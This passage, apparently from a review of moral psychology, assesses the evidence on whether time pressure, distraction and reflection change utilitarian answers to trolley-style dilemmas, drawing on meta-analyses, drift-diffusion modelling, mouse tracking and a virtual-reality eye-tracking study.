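The table compares the experiments that report percentages for a hurried and an unhurried condition.

| Experiment | Time limit | Comparison | Dilemmas | Utilitarian, hurried | Utilitarian, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
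| Cummins and Cummins | about 6 s | no limit | personal force, intended harm | 36% | 43% |
| Cummins and Cummins | about 6 s | no limit | no personal force, side effect | 39% | 54% |
| Tinghög and colleagues | 35 s, with reading | 35 s delay | footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues | 35 s, with reading | 35 s delay | switch | 66% | 59% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 5 s | no limit, same people | switch | 53% | 44% |
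| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues | 8 s | no limit | footbridge-like | 22% | 22% |
| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues | 8 s | no limit | switch-like | 71% | 68% |

The length of the time limit doesn't explain why the studies' results differ. Participants gave more utilitarian answers under a five-second limit in Japan and fewer under a limit of about six seconds in Illinois, while an eight-second limit made no clear difference in Padua.

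Distraction produces equally mixed results. Zheng and colleagues had 102 Chinese students memorise a pattern of dots while deciding what they would do in four dilemmas. Students with a complicated pattern were *more* willing to sacrifice one person for five than students with an easy one. In a second version of each dilemma, a friend was about to carry out the sacrifice and the student could stop him, so the utilitarian choice was to do nothing. In this version, the difficulty of the pattern made no difference to their choices.

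The researchers argue that people need attention to worry about being responsible for a harm they cause, so distraction makes them more willing to act. This resembles Hashimoto and colleagues' account of responsibility, but it is roughly the reverse of Greene's theory, because here the slow process leads people to refuse. It also conflicts with the idea that distracted people prefer inaction, since such a general preference should have made them less willing to throw the switch themselves.

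### The average effect

With results this mixed, an average is more informative than any single experiment. A meta-analysis published in 2024 combines 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants in total. It covers four ways of encouraging or hindering deliberation:

- time limits and enforced delays
- cognitive load, such as the digit and dot tasks
- "induction", which means instructions or exercises intended to put people in a thoughtful or an intuitive frame of mind
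- "ego depletion", which means tiring or stressing people, for example by keeping them awake

The meta-analysis expressed each effect as g, which works like the effect sizes in Klenk's review. A positive g means people with more opportunity to deliberate gave more utilitarian answers, as Greene predicts.

The average effect was small (g = 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). If 50% of a hurried group approved of a sacrifice, a g of 0.06 would mean that 52% or 53% of an unhurried group approved. Even the top of the interval would mean only about 55%.

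The p-value of 0.057 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The data are equally consistent with deliberation having no effect and with it having a very small effect in the predicted direction. The case against even a small effect comes mainly from signs of publication bias. Chance should make some small studies come out against the theory, but hardly any of the published ones do.

Several methods can correct for this, but all involve some guesswork. "Trim-and-fill" adds imaginary studies until the results are symmetrical. Here it added 17, and the average fell to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. PET-PEESE uses the relation between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.11, a significant effect in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction. Because PET-PEESE tends to overcorrect, the meta-analyst sensibly treats this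 as a sign that there is no effect rather than as evidence that deliberation makes people less utilitarian.

The meta-analysis also includes a few studies that were not peer-reviewed, and these support the same conclusion. Their average effect was −0.05, compared with 0.08 for the peer-reviewed studies, although 12 results are too few for a firm comparison. Several of the 12 come from a 2010 Harvard master's thesis, which found that neither a memory task nor an eight-second limit interfered with utilitarian judgement.

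Of the 109 separate results in the meta-analysis, 33 tested time limits or delays alone, and their average did not differ significantly from zero. Neither did the averages for cognitive load, induction and ego depletion. Only the studies that combined several methods, which include the experiments by Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo, had a significant average. It was −0.09, again in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

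An average near zero can hide real effects that cancel out, and the results did vary more than chance alone would produce. The average effect was 0.15 in studies of students and also in studies of Europeans. Both are statistically significant, but dual-process theory doesn't explain why deliberation should matter more for students or Europeans. A few differences are likely to appear by chance when the same data are divided in seven or eight ways.

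The meta-analysis covers only judgements, not hypothetical choices such as answers to "Would you push?", which a deadline might affect differently. The experiments in Padua and China did ask for choices, and neither found the fall in utilitarian answers that Greene's theory predicts. But two modest student samples aren't enough to establish whether time pressure changes what people choose.

### Can dual-process theory survive this?

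A defender of the theory can argue that the methods were too weak, because the time limits were too generous or the dot patterns too easy to remember. Just over half of the results in the meta-analysis come from studies that checked whether their method had worked, and nearly all of those checks succeeded. The results with a successful check averaged 0.11, which is significant and is the best evidence for the theory in the meta-analysis.

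This evidence isn't very strong, though. The average for these studies did not differ significantly from the averages for studies with a failed check or no check. The most common check only compared response times, which can show that a deadline made people answer sooner but not that it interrupted any reasoning. And if weak methods were hiding the effect, the studies that combined several methods should have come closest to revealing it, but their average effect was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

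The meta-analyst also argues, and it seems right, that if the methods were too weak to interfere with reasoning, we can learn nothing from the experiments, including those Greene's supporters have cited for years.

Another defence is that hurried people may not understand the dilemma, especially when a short limit includes reading time. Misunderstanding makes answers more random, which could hide a real effect or create a false one. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) makes a related criticism of the whole method, which is that researchers who classify answers as utilitarian or deontological implicitly assume that people never choose an option by mistake. Hurried people probably make more mistakes, in which case some of their refusals would be failed attempts to save the five.

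But poor comprehension can't explain all the null results. Telling people to think carefully doesn't reduce their reading time, and the average effect of induction was not significant either. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, confusion should have moved answers to the switch case closer to an even split, but they moved further from it.

The choice of dilemmas doesn't appear to explain the lack of a clear effect either. Greene and colleagues recommended testing the theory only with personal dilemmas, particularly those that divide people, because in an easy case one process determines the choice whatever the deadline. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas and 0.05 in those that used only divisive personal dilemmas. Neither differs significantly from zero. The average for personal dilemmas was slightly lower than the average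 for impersonal ones.

A stronger objection is that a deadline might weaken both concern for outcomes and aversion to harm, in which case yes-or-no answers might not change. Process dissociation could detect this because it measures the two separately, and the meta-analysis includes 12 studies that used it, with 2,577 participants. Deliberation raised U, the measure of concern for outcomes, by an average of 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23 and p = 0.079. That isn't significant, but the interval includes effects large enough to matter. The existing evidence leaves this objection more open than the others, and a large preregistered experiment with process dissociation could test it.

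Some of Greene's critics argue that sacrificial dilemmas don't measure utilitarian thinking at all. The meta-analyst has some sympathy with this view but notes that a defender of Greene's theory who accepted it would lose most of the theory's support, which comes from the same dilemmas. A defender could also complain about the quality of the studies, since many were small, nearly half reported no check on their method, and very few were preregistered, but the early results in Greene's favour have these faults too.

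If the theory is wrong about timing, something else must explain why deliberation matters so little. Tinghög and colleagues suggest that people apply rules such as "don't do harm" and "maximize life saved" without effort. Participants may have reasoned about these rules a great deal years before the experiment.

A second possibility is that outcomes and moral rules come to mind together and compete from the start. Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, discuss a "conflict model" of this kind as an alternative to the idea that reasoning has to override an earlier intuition. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) provides some support for this model. Participants were less confident and found the decision harder when outcomes and moral rules conflicted, and a demanding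 memory task did not reduce their sensitivity to the conflict. People apparently notice both sides of a dilemma without much effort.

### Helping someone in a hurry

Time pressure can have large effects on a different kind of moral choice. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave Chinese students 30 everyday situations in which somebody is in danger while the participant is busy with an important task. Participants chose whether to drop the task and help or to carry on and ignore the request.

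They set their limits with a pilot study in which 40 students read the situations and pressed a key as soon as they had finished. The moderate limit was the average time minus one standard deviation (3.0 seconds), and the strict limit was the average minus two (1.9 seconds). They reasoned that if decision times follow a normal distribution, 84% of people need longer than one standard deviation below the average. But the pilot measured reading time, not decision time, so the 84% may not apply. In the main experiments, participants read each situation at their own pace and the clock started only when they reached the decision screen, so they could have already decided by then.

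Students chose to help more often when they had less time to decide. Among 150 students, those with no time limit chose to help 34% of the time. The figure rose to 62% with a limit of 3.0 seconds and 69% with a limit of 1.9 seconds. In a second experiment, with 120 students, Zhang and Huang replaced the name of the person in danger with the name of a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger.

| Person in danger | No limit | 3.0 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
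|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Acquaintance | 62% | 68% | 75% |
| Stranger | 19% | 28% | 35% |

The students helped more under time pressure regardless of who was in danger, but who that person was affected their choices far more than the deadline did. Time pressure made the least difference to helping friends, probably because nearly everyone helped them anyway. Guessing can't explain the pattern, because it would have lowered the rates of helping friends and acquaintances towards one half. A tendency to press the F key when rushed could explain it, since that key always meant helping.

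The size of the effect is uncertain. The strict limit raised helping by 34 percentage points in the first experiment but by only 7 to 16 in the second. The statistics reported for the first experiment are also inconsistent. The test result implies that time pressure accounted for about 70% of the variation between students, but the paper reports 34%.

Zhang and Huang found more helping under time pressure, but this doesn't show whether intuition is deontological or utilitarian. They explain their results with dual-process theory, arguing that hurried people rely on intuition and that intuition favours deontological answers, which here means helping. But in a helping dilemma, unlike a sacrificial one, nobody has to harm anyone, and saving a person from danger will usually do more good than finishing a piece of work. Duty and outcomes are therefore both reasons to help, and only self-interest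 is a reason not to.

The results are instead evidence about whether people's first impulse is selfish or generous. The psychologist David Rand and colleagues have proposed that cooperation and generosity usually benefit people in daily life, so they become habits, and people need time to notice when selfishness would benefit them more. Other researchers think that the first impulse is selfish and that people need time to remember their obligations. Zhang and Huang's findings support Rand's view, provided that their participants would have done what they said.

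That is an important caveat, because the students gave up nothing by choosing to help, and someone with 1.9 seconds to answer might simply pick the option that sounds better. Time pressure had no such effect when real money was at stake. Tinghög and colleagues also had their participants choose between keeping a small sum and giving it to a charity, knowing that one of their paid decisions would count. Those who had to decide within seven seconds gave the money away 44% of the time, compared with 46% for those who had to wait seven seconds. The time limits were longer than Zhang and Huang's, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

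Time pressure can also make costly moral behaviour rarer. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), players in a cooperation game could pay to punish a partner. Time pressure reduced moral punishment, and pauses for deliberation increased it. If a deadline can increase hypothetical helping, reduce costly punishment and leave donations unchanged, its effect must depend on the choice people face, so a result from one kind of moral decision does not reliably predict the result for another.

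## What does a fast answer reveal about how it was reached?

A fast answer reveals very little by itself. People answer quickly when they clearly prefer one option, and a clear preference can come from a gut reaction or from weighing both sides and finding one much stronger. Even so, response times provided some of the earliest support for dual-process theory. In 2001 Greene and colleagues reported that people who approved of the sacrifice in personal dilemmas took longer to answer than people who refused, but found no such gap in impersonal dilemmas. One would expect this pattern if approval requires overriding an emotional reaction.

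In *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, Koop (2013) found the same gap among 91 psychology students. In personal dilemmas, they took an average of 4.2 seconds to approve the action and 3.6 seconds to refuse. But in some of these dilemmas, such as whether a man may push his unpleasant boss off a roof, nearly everyone refuses at once. Those quick answers lower the average time for deontological answers (refusals), and the same dilemmas get too few approvals to lower the average for approvals much. When Koop kept only the dilemmas in which more than 5% of participants had approved the action, the averages were 4.21 seconds for approvals and 4.17 for refusals. A 2009 reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues had already traced Greene's original result to a few dilemmas with similarly one-sided answers.

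### Easy choices are fast

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, describe the general mistake of inferring that a choice came from an automatic process because it was quick. Automatic processes should be quick, but other processes may be too. Some dual-process researchers define intuition without reference to speed. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in a commentary also titled *Rethinking fast and slow*, define intuitive processes as those that a stimulus triggers autonomously, and deliberate ones as those that use working memory.

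Krajbich and colleagues imagine two researchers who want to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. One happens to offer excellent ales and cheap bourbons, so her participants usually choose ale, and they choose it quickly because the choice is easy. The other offers good bourbons and dull ales and gets the opposite result. Each could claim to have discovered an intuition, but their results would only reflect the quality of the drinks they offered.

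The researchers then reproduced the problem with real money. Each of 25 people made 70 choices between two ways of dividing a sum with a stranger, one more selfish and one more generous. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. Participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so it was usually the easier choice, and its speed need not mean that selfishness is intuitive. The more selfish a participant was overall, the longer they took over generous choices compared with selfish ones. People who chose each option about half the time took almost equally long over both. Selfish and generous choices also took equally long when the researchers estimated that people preferred the chosen option equally strongly.

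Another experiment changed which choice was faster by changing the payoffs. Each of 175 students in Zurich received 40 units of money and could contribute any amount to a group of four. Every contributed unit paid each member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, depending on the round.

| Payment to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of students | Slower half of students |
|---|---|---|---|
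| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster students were more selfish when contributing was expensive and more generous when it was cheap. The gap in the middle row isn't statistically significant. David Rand and colleagues had used that middle payment in an earlier experiment, found that faster people gave more, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) later argued, in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, that response times instead reflect how conflicted people feel, since people who contribute an intermediate amount take longer than those at either extreme.

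Choices about money are not moral dilemmas, but Jonathan Baron and colleagues had raised the same problem for Greene's data in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012). The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it predicts whether a pupil will solve a problem from the pupil's ability and the problem's difficulty. Here, "ability" (A) is a person's general tendency to give utilitarian answers, and "difficulty" (D) is how strongly a dilemma discourages them:

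P(utilitarian answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D)))

A person with A = 1 who faces a dilemma with D = 3 has a 12% chance of giving a utilitarian answer. If D is also 1, the chance is 50%, and neither answer is easier for that person. Greene's theory still predicts that utilitarian answers will be slower on average, because many of them should come from an override, which takes time.

In 2017 Baron and Burcu Gürçay tested this prediction in a meta-analysis of 26 data sets. When people were equally likely to give either answer (A equals D), utilitarian and deontological answers took equally long on average, and this held for all three kinds of moral question in the data. Defenders of the theory could explain the equal times by saying that everyone who is evenly torn deliberates, including those who end up refusing, but they would then have to give up the idea that people who refuse haven't deliberated.

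### How one process can produce fast and slow answers

The drift-diffusion model explains choices and response times together. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence about which of two options is better. The running total starts at zero and drifts, on average, towards the option the person prefers. When it reaches a threshold on either side, the person chooses. Three numbers describe the process:

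- v is the average drift per unit of time, and is larger when the person prefers one option more strongly.
- a is the distance from the starting point to either threshold, and is larger when the person is more cautious.
- s is the amount of noise.

The probability of choosing the preferred option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

and the mean decision time, not counting the time it takes to read the question or press a key, is

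T = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the Rasch formula with 2va/s² in place of A − D.

A person with v = 0.5, s = 1 and a threshold of a = 1 has 2va/s² = 1, so they choose the preferred option 73% of the time, and their mean decision time is 2 × tanh(0.5) = 0.92. If a deadline makes them lower the threshold to 0.5, they choose the preferred option only 62% of the time, and the mean decision time falls to 0.24. They are deciding on less evidence, but their values haven't changed and no second process has taken over. The table gives the results for other strengths of preference, with s = 1 throughout.

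| Strength of preference (v) | Preferred option, a = 1 | Mean time, a = 1 | Preferred option, a = 0.5 | Mean time, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 88% | 0.19 |

Comparing the table's rows shows that stronger preferences make choices faster, whichever option is preferred. Comparing its columns shows that a lower threshold makes choices faster but less consistent. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and *Toward a Unified View of the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off*, by Standage, Wang and colleagues, treats it as a general feature of decision making. A moral dilemma has no agreed right answer, so "accuracy" here only means choosing the option one prefers on balance.

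The model also explains the gap that Greene found in 2001. In this simple version, both answers to any one dilemma take equally long on average. But suppose 100 people answer two dilemmas. In the first, everybody strongly prefers to refuse (v = 2), so 98 refuse and two approve, with a mean time of 0.48. In the second, nobody has a preference, so 50 refuse and 50 approve, with a mean time of 1.00. Across both dilemmas, refusals average 0.66 and approvals 0.98. Approvals are slower on average only because nearly all of them come from the second dilemma, where both answers take longer.

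Time pressure can therefore push any rate of approval towards 50%. Like guessing, it can make a majority answer less common and a minority answer more common, but participants don't have to guess outright for this to happen. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, approval in the footbridge case was 15% after a delay and 25% under pressure. If all participants were alike, a threshold 37% lower would be enough to explain the difference.

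But a lower threshold can't explain every result, because it can't move a rate further from 50% or across it. In the same experiment, approval in the switch case rose from 59% to 66%. Among Cummins and Cummins's students, approval of harm as a side effect was 54% without a deadline and 39% with one. If that drop wasn't chance, something other than the threshold must have changed.

One candidate is a head start. The running total may begin nearer to one threshold, because the person leans that way before considering the details. If it starts at z instead of zero, the probability of reaching the upper threshold is

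P = (1 − exp(−2v(a + z)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va/s²))

Suppose the evidence favours approval (v = 0.5, s = 1) but the person starts 0.3 closer to refusing (z = −0.3). With a threshold of 1, they approve 58% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, they approve only 29% of the time, because the same head start covers more of the distance to refusal. Dual-process theory predicts this sort of large drop under time pressure.

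A head start for one answer is a weak defense of the theory, for two reasons. Krajbich and colleagues point out that single-process models can include such a bias, so a head start isn't evidence for a second process. Which answer has the head start also differs between experiments. Cummins and Cummins's results suggest that it is refusing, whereas the switch case in Tinghög and colleagues' experiment and the answers of Hashimoto and colleagues' students suggest that it is approving.

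Pärnamets, Balkenius and Richardson (2014) adapted the diffusion model to moral questions in *Modelling moral choice as a diffusion process dependent on visual fixations*, making the process depend on where a person is looking. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026), a theoretical work, traces the difficulty of a dilemma to a single act of weighing two principles to decide which takes precedence. On that view, a slow answer means the two principles were close in weight.

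### Is there a first impulse to override?

Since response times can't show whether people override a first impulse, some researchers have tried to record that impulse directly. The simplest method is to ask participants twice, as De Neys (2020) describes in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, under a strict deadline and while remembering a complicated visual pattern. They then see the dilemma again and can take as long as they like to give a final answer.

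If utilitarian answers come from correcting an impulse to refuse, most people whose final answer is utilitarian should have refused at first. Suppose 60 people in 100 give a utilitarian final answer. Under this theory, well over half of those 60 should have started with a refusal, compared with about 30 if first answers were pure guesses. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys published a series of these experiments in 2019 and found that, in the vast majority of cases, people who ended with a utilitarian answer had given it the first time.

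People who answer the same question twice may want to seem consistent, which would reduce switching, but that can't explain why they gave utilitarian answers the first time. A more serious problem is that the deadline and the memory task may not have stopped all deliberation. De Neys relies on earlier research to show that they do, mostly on reasoning problems that take more deliberation than comparing five with one. If quickly comparing two numbers counts as deliberation, people may still have been able to do it. But a process that takes a few seconds and only the attention left over from a memory task isn't the slow, effortful deliberation in Greene's theory.

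In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) calls the underlying assumption "exclusivity", meaning that intuition cannot produce one type of answer. He grants that Greene never applied it to every moral question. For example, nobody needs to deliberate before telling a white lie to save five people. But he argues that the assumption lacks solid support even in the standard cases about killing, for which Greene designed the theory.

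Another way to look for the impulse is to test whether people who refuse to sacrifice someone notice the argument for doing so. *Dual processes and moral conflict*, discussed earlier, reports three online studies that began with 261, 189 and 200 people. Everyone answered two ordinary sacrificial dilemmas and two in which the sacrifice would kill more people than it saved, for example by turning a trolley away from one man and onto five. If people who refuse never consider the numbers, they should be equally confident in their answers to both kinds.

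In the first study, people rated themselves 0.66 points less confident, on a seven-point scale, when they refused a useful sacrifice than when they refused a pointless one. In the second study, the difference was 0.64 points. In the third, participants rated difficulty and inner conflict instead, and both were about 0.6 points higher for useful sacrifices. Half of the participants had to remember a complicated pattern of dots and the other half an easy one, but the harder task did not change any of these differences. In the combined data, a model without an effect of memory load was at least 32 times better supported than a model with one.

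A single process of weighing reasons could explain Białek and De Neys's results, although they conclude that people have a utilitarian intuition as well as a deontological one. Refusing to kill one person to save five is a closer decision than refusing to kill five to save one, so anybody who weighs the reasons in a single process will be less sure of it.

The studies also can't show what happened in the first second or two, because participants didn't have to hurry and typically took around 15 seconds to read the second part of the dilemma and answer it. The analysis excluded about a quarter of the participants in each study because they remembered the dots badly, and the rule was stricter for those with the complicated pattern. The people who remained in that group may have been the ones who found the task least distracting.

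One result from the same studies supports Greene. People given the harder pattern were less willing to make a useful sacrifice when asked "Would you do it?", but the pattern's difficulty had no significant effect when they were asked whether the act was morally acceptable. Attention may therefore matter more to choices than to judgements, although Zheng and colleagues later found that distracted students were more willing to act.

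Koop looked for people's first impulse in how they moved a computer mouse. Students in his experiment read a story, clicked a start box at the bottom of the screen, and then saw the proposed action along with "yes" and "no" boxes in the upper corners. A computer recorded the position of the mouse pointer 100 times a second. If people have to override an impulse to refuse, they should first move the pointer towards "no" and then turn towards "yes". Koop and a colleague had seen turns like this in choices between gambles, where people who ended up taking a risk to win money first moved towards the safe option.

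Pointer movements in the moral dilemmas showed no sign that students changed their minds more often before approving than before refusing. In personal dilemmas, the pointer crossed the middle of the screen 0.94 times on average when students approved and 1.03 times when they refused. The method seemed to work, since the pointer took a more winding path in dilemmas that students rated as difficult.

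In a second experiment, with 96 students, Koop replaced "yes" and "no" with short descriptions of two actions and their outcomes. Students now had to read the options before choosing, so they had less chance to decide before moving the mouse. This time there were more crossings before refusals than before approvals, 1.57 against 1.31 in personal dilemmas. This reversal counts against Greene, but Koop advises caution because it largely disappeared when he removed a few dilemmas that nearly everyone had answered in the utilitarian way. Lopsided dilemmas were also a problem in the earlier evidence, where they favored Greene.

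The differences in response time between personal and impersonal dilemmas appeared while the pointer was moving, which suggests that students were still deciding. These data would not show an impulse that came and went before the hand moved, however. Gürçay and Baron later replicated the mouse-tracking result. In *Challenges for the sequential two-system model of moral judgement* (2017), they also found that neither the speed of a judgement nor the personal nature of a dilemma reliably predicted which answer people gave.

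### Do people who reason more answer differently?

The remaining evidence for a link between deliberation and utilitarian answers comes from comparing people with each other. Much of it uses the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of riddles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

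*Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reviews how scores on this test relate to answers to moral dilemmas. A study of 41 people found a correlation of 0.39 between scores and utilitarian judgement. Three larger studies, with 246 to 316 people, found correlations of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.00. Weighted by sample size, the four average about 0.09. Taking the test just before the dilemmas, which might put people in a reflective mood, made answers more utilitarian in a study of 91 people but not in one of 297.

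Scores on the riddles depend on both intelligence and the willingness to question a first thought. Bostyn and colleagues measured intelligence alone. Two groups of Belgian students, 421 in all, had 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 logic problems as they could, and 254 North Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test. Across the three studies, the correlation between intelligence and a preference for utilitarian answers was −0.02. The data were 7.2 times more likely if there was no link than if there was the positive link one might expect from dual-process theory.

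Bostyn and colleagues argue that intelligence could matter in these dilemmas, even though anyone can see that five is more than one, because the hard part is deciding whether saving five lives outweighs the norms against killing. They infer that any link between reflection and utilitarian answers must come from people's motivation to think rather than their ability. However, they reached this conclusion by elimination, without measuring motivation. Ten vocabulary questions are also a limited measure of intelligence, and the Belgian samples came from a single university, where scores probably vary less than in the general population.

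Patil and colleagues (2021) judged Greene's theory more favourably. They ran eight studies using process dissociation, questionnaires, reasoning tasks and brain measurements. People who reasoned better or more reflectively showed more concern for outcomes without being less averse to harm.

Their result is hard to reconcile with Bostyn and colleagues' if the important trait is ability, but less so if it is a reflective style of thinking. Either way, a difference between people doesn't show what happens during a decision. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that motivated people may take longer, which gives their first emotional reaction time to fade. In Baron and Gürçay's meta-analysis, people who gave more utilitarian answers overall also tended to be slower, which offers some support for this explanation. But if a few extra seconds were enough to make answers more utilitarian, an enforced delay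 should make everyone's answers more utilitarian, and delays have had no consistent effect. It seems more likely that reflective people hold somewhat different moral views, perhaps because they have thought about such questions before, and that those views come to mind quickly.

Experiments that prompt people to reflect don't clearly show that reflection makes them favour outcomes either. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made participants more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences.

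## What do eye movements and pupils show about deliberation?

Eye movements show what people look at before they choose, and pupil size shows roughly when they become aroused or think hard. So far, neither measure has separated a gut reaction from careful reasoning. Both are useful because they cover the seconds between a question and its answer without relying on participants' accounts of their own thinking. Only a few researchers have used them with trolley cases, and several of the best-known gaze experiments on moral choice used other questions.

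### What the measurements can indicate

An eye tracker films the eye and calculates which part of a scene a person is looking at. The eyes rest on one spot for a few tenths of a second, a pause called a fixation, and then jump to another. People see fine detail only where their eyes point, so fixations show which information they took in and in what order, but not what they thought about it. For example, a person who stares at a victim might feel guilty or might be guessing the victim's age.

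Researchers often infer from fixations where people direct their attention, but conspicuous things can also attract attention involuntarily (Pleskac, 2023). A picture of five workmen may attract more looks than a picture of one man simply because there is more in it.

Where people look is closely linked to what they choose. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes a strong tendency for the last fixation before a choice to fall on the chosen option. When people judge which of two faces is more attractive, for example, their gaze gradually shifts towards the face they end up picking. The psychologist Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues called this the gaze cascade, and proposed that people look longer at what they like, which makes them like it more. But *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* cites later experiments that found similar shifts when people were not judging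 what they preferred, so the shift may just be part of settling on any answer.

Pupil size is harder to interpret than eye movements. Pupils widen in dim light, under emotional arousal and during mental effort, so experimenters have to keep the brightness constant to learn anything from them. Even then, experimenters can't tell from a wide pupil whether a participant is horrified at killing someone or making an effort to weigh one life against five, and a test of Greene's theory has to distinguish the two.

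### Driving a virtual trolley

The most detailed attempt to measure eye movements and pupils in trolley cases is *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations* (Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues, 2014). Wearing virtual reality headsets, 66 German students sat in the cockpit of a trolley travelling through a tunnel at 72 km/h. At the junction ahead, another full trolley blocked the middle track, and they had to steer left or right with the arrow keys. After 4.3 seconds a beep sounded and a person became visible on each side track. The students then had 2.5 seconds to respond before the trolley reached the junction. The screen went black just before the trolley hit anyone.

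The students faced three one-against-one dilemmas: a man or a woman, a white or a dark-skinned person, and a person facing the trolley or the same person facing away. Each dilemma had ten trials, mixed with ten in which the tracks were empty, to keep students from pressing keys without thinking. Doing nothing was not a real option in these dilemmas, because students who pressed no key hit the other trolley. The researchers discarded those trials, about 2% of the total.

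A fourth condition, which always came last, was close to the switch case, with the student as the driver. Ten people stood on the track ahead and one on a single side track. If the student did nothing, the ten died.

| Dilemma | Whom students sacrificed | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people or one | the one, in 96% of trials | 1.12 s |
| Man or woman | the man, in 58% | 1.42 s |
| White or dark-skinned person | the white person, in 49% | 1.42 s |
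| Facing or facing away | the person facing, in 48% | 1.35 s |

In the group dilemma, 55 of the 66 students sacrificed the single person every time. One student killed the ten in all ten trials. The others who killed the group said they did so by accident because they reacted too late. Freezing counted as a choice, so the 96% figure probably understates the students' preference for saving the ten.

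Some of the students heard harsh noise music during this part. Skulmowski and colleagues expected the music to frustrate them and lead them to kill more people. It widened their pupils but hardly changed their choices, with the single person dying in 95.3% of trials with music and 96.3% without.

The preference for sparing women was small but statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval for sacrificing the man runs from 54% to 63%). Students sacrificed men and women about equally often in the first five trials and sacrificed men more often after that. The researchers think that students became aware of a social norm that women come first and began to follow it. They report that students who scored higher on a test of wanting to make a good impression sacrificed men slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.25. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the correlation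 was only just significant (p = 0.041) and choices did not vary significantly with the trial number, so the shift may be due to chance. If the shift is real, it suggests that the preference comes from repeated experience of the dilemma.

The two null results should be interpreted separately. For ethnicity, the researchers predicted that students would at first sacrifice the dark-skinned person more often and then deliberately balance their choices. But in the first trial, exactly half of the students who answered sacrificed the dark-skinned person. The researchers take the overall balance as confirmation that students balanced their choices, but random choices would produce the same result. If every student had chosen at random, the standard deviation of their individual percentages would have been about 16 points, and it was actually 15.

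For body orientation, however, the standard deviation was 28 points, far more than chance would produce. Many students probably had consistent preferences that cancelled out, leaving no effect on the average choice. Some students explained afterwards that they had hit the person facing them because that person could see the trolley coming and get off the track. Others may have been unwilling to drive at somebody who was looking at them.

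Students may also have split evenly because they hadn't seen the victims properly. A virtual fog hid the figures at first, and the informative parts, mainly the faces, were small. Skulmowski and colleagues estimate that seeing the scene took one to two seconds, and argue partly on that basis that 2.5 seconds left little time for deliberation. But the students answered after about 1.4 seconds on average, so some probably pressed a key before they knew who was on both tracks.

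### Why was the group dilemma fastest?

Skulmowski and colleagues predicted that students would answer the group dilemma fastest, because ten against one is an obvious difference. In their results section, they conclude that people can make simple utilitarian decisions faster. In their discussion, however, they take the same result as a sign that the group dilemma "requires a stronger cognitive elaboration". This is backwards, because faster answers don't indicate more elaboration. Slower answers might, though even that inference is unsafe.

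The response times are also unreliable. A software fault made some students' recorded times longer than their real ones, by an amount that differed between students. The researchers removed times above 2.5 seconds, which were impossible, but any inflated times below that limit stayed in. They argue that the comparison between dilemmas is still sound because every student faced all four. That is true only if each student's error stayed the same throughout the session.

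Even with perfect timing, the comparison would be weak evidence about moral thinking. By the time students reached the group dilemma, they had driven the trolley through dozens of trials. They could tell ten people from one by their outlines, without looking at any faces. There was also only one side track, so a student who had decided to save the ten only had to notice which side it was on.

The researchers conclude that dual-process theory can explain their findings, and it can, because Greene expects people to feel little emotional resistance to diverting a trolley. But any theory in which people make easy choices quickly can also explain the findings, and a choice that people make the same way 96% of the time is clearly easy.

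### What the pupils and the gaze added

Only 41 of the 66 students provided usable eye data, because the headset slipped or the tracker lost the pupil for the others. In every dilemma, their pupils narrowed slightly after the people appeared, widened to a peak around the moment of decision, and then narrowed sharply. In the one-against-one dilemmas, the widening began at about the time of the average key press, so most of it came after the choice.

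In those dilemmas the trolley was leaving a dark tunnel during the measurement, and brighter light narrows the pupil, which may explain part of the sharp narrowing at the end. The lighting was steady in the group dilemma, where the narrowing was weaker but still present. Brighter light can't explain the peak, since it would have made the pupil narrower, not wider.

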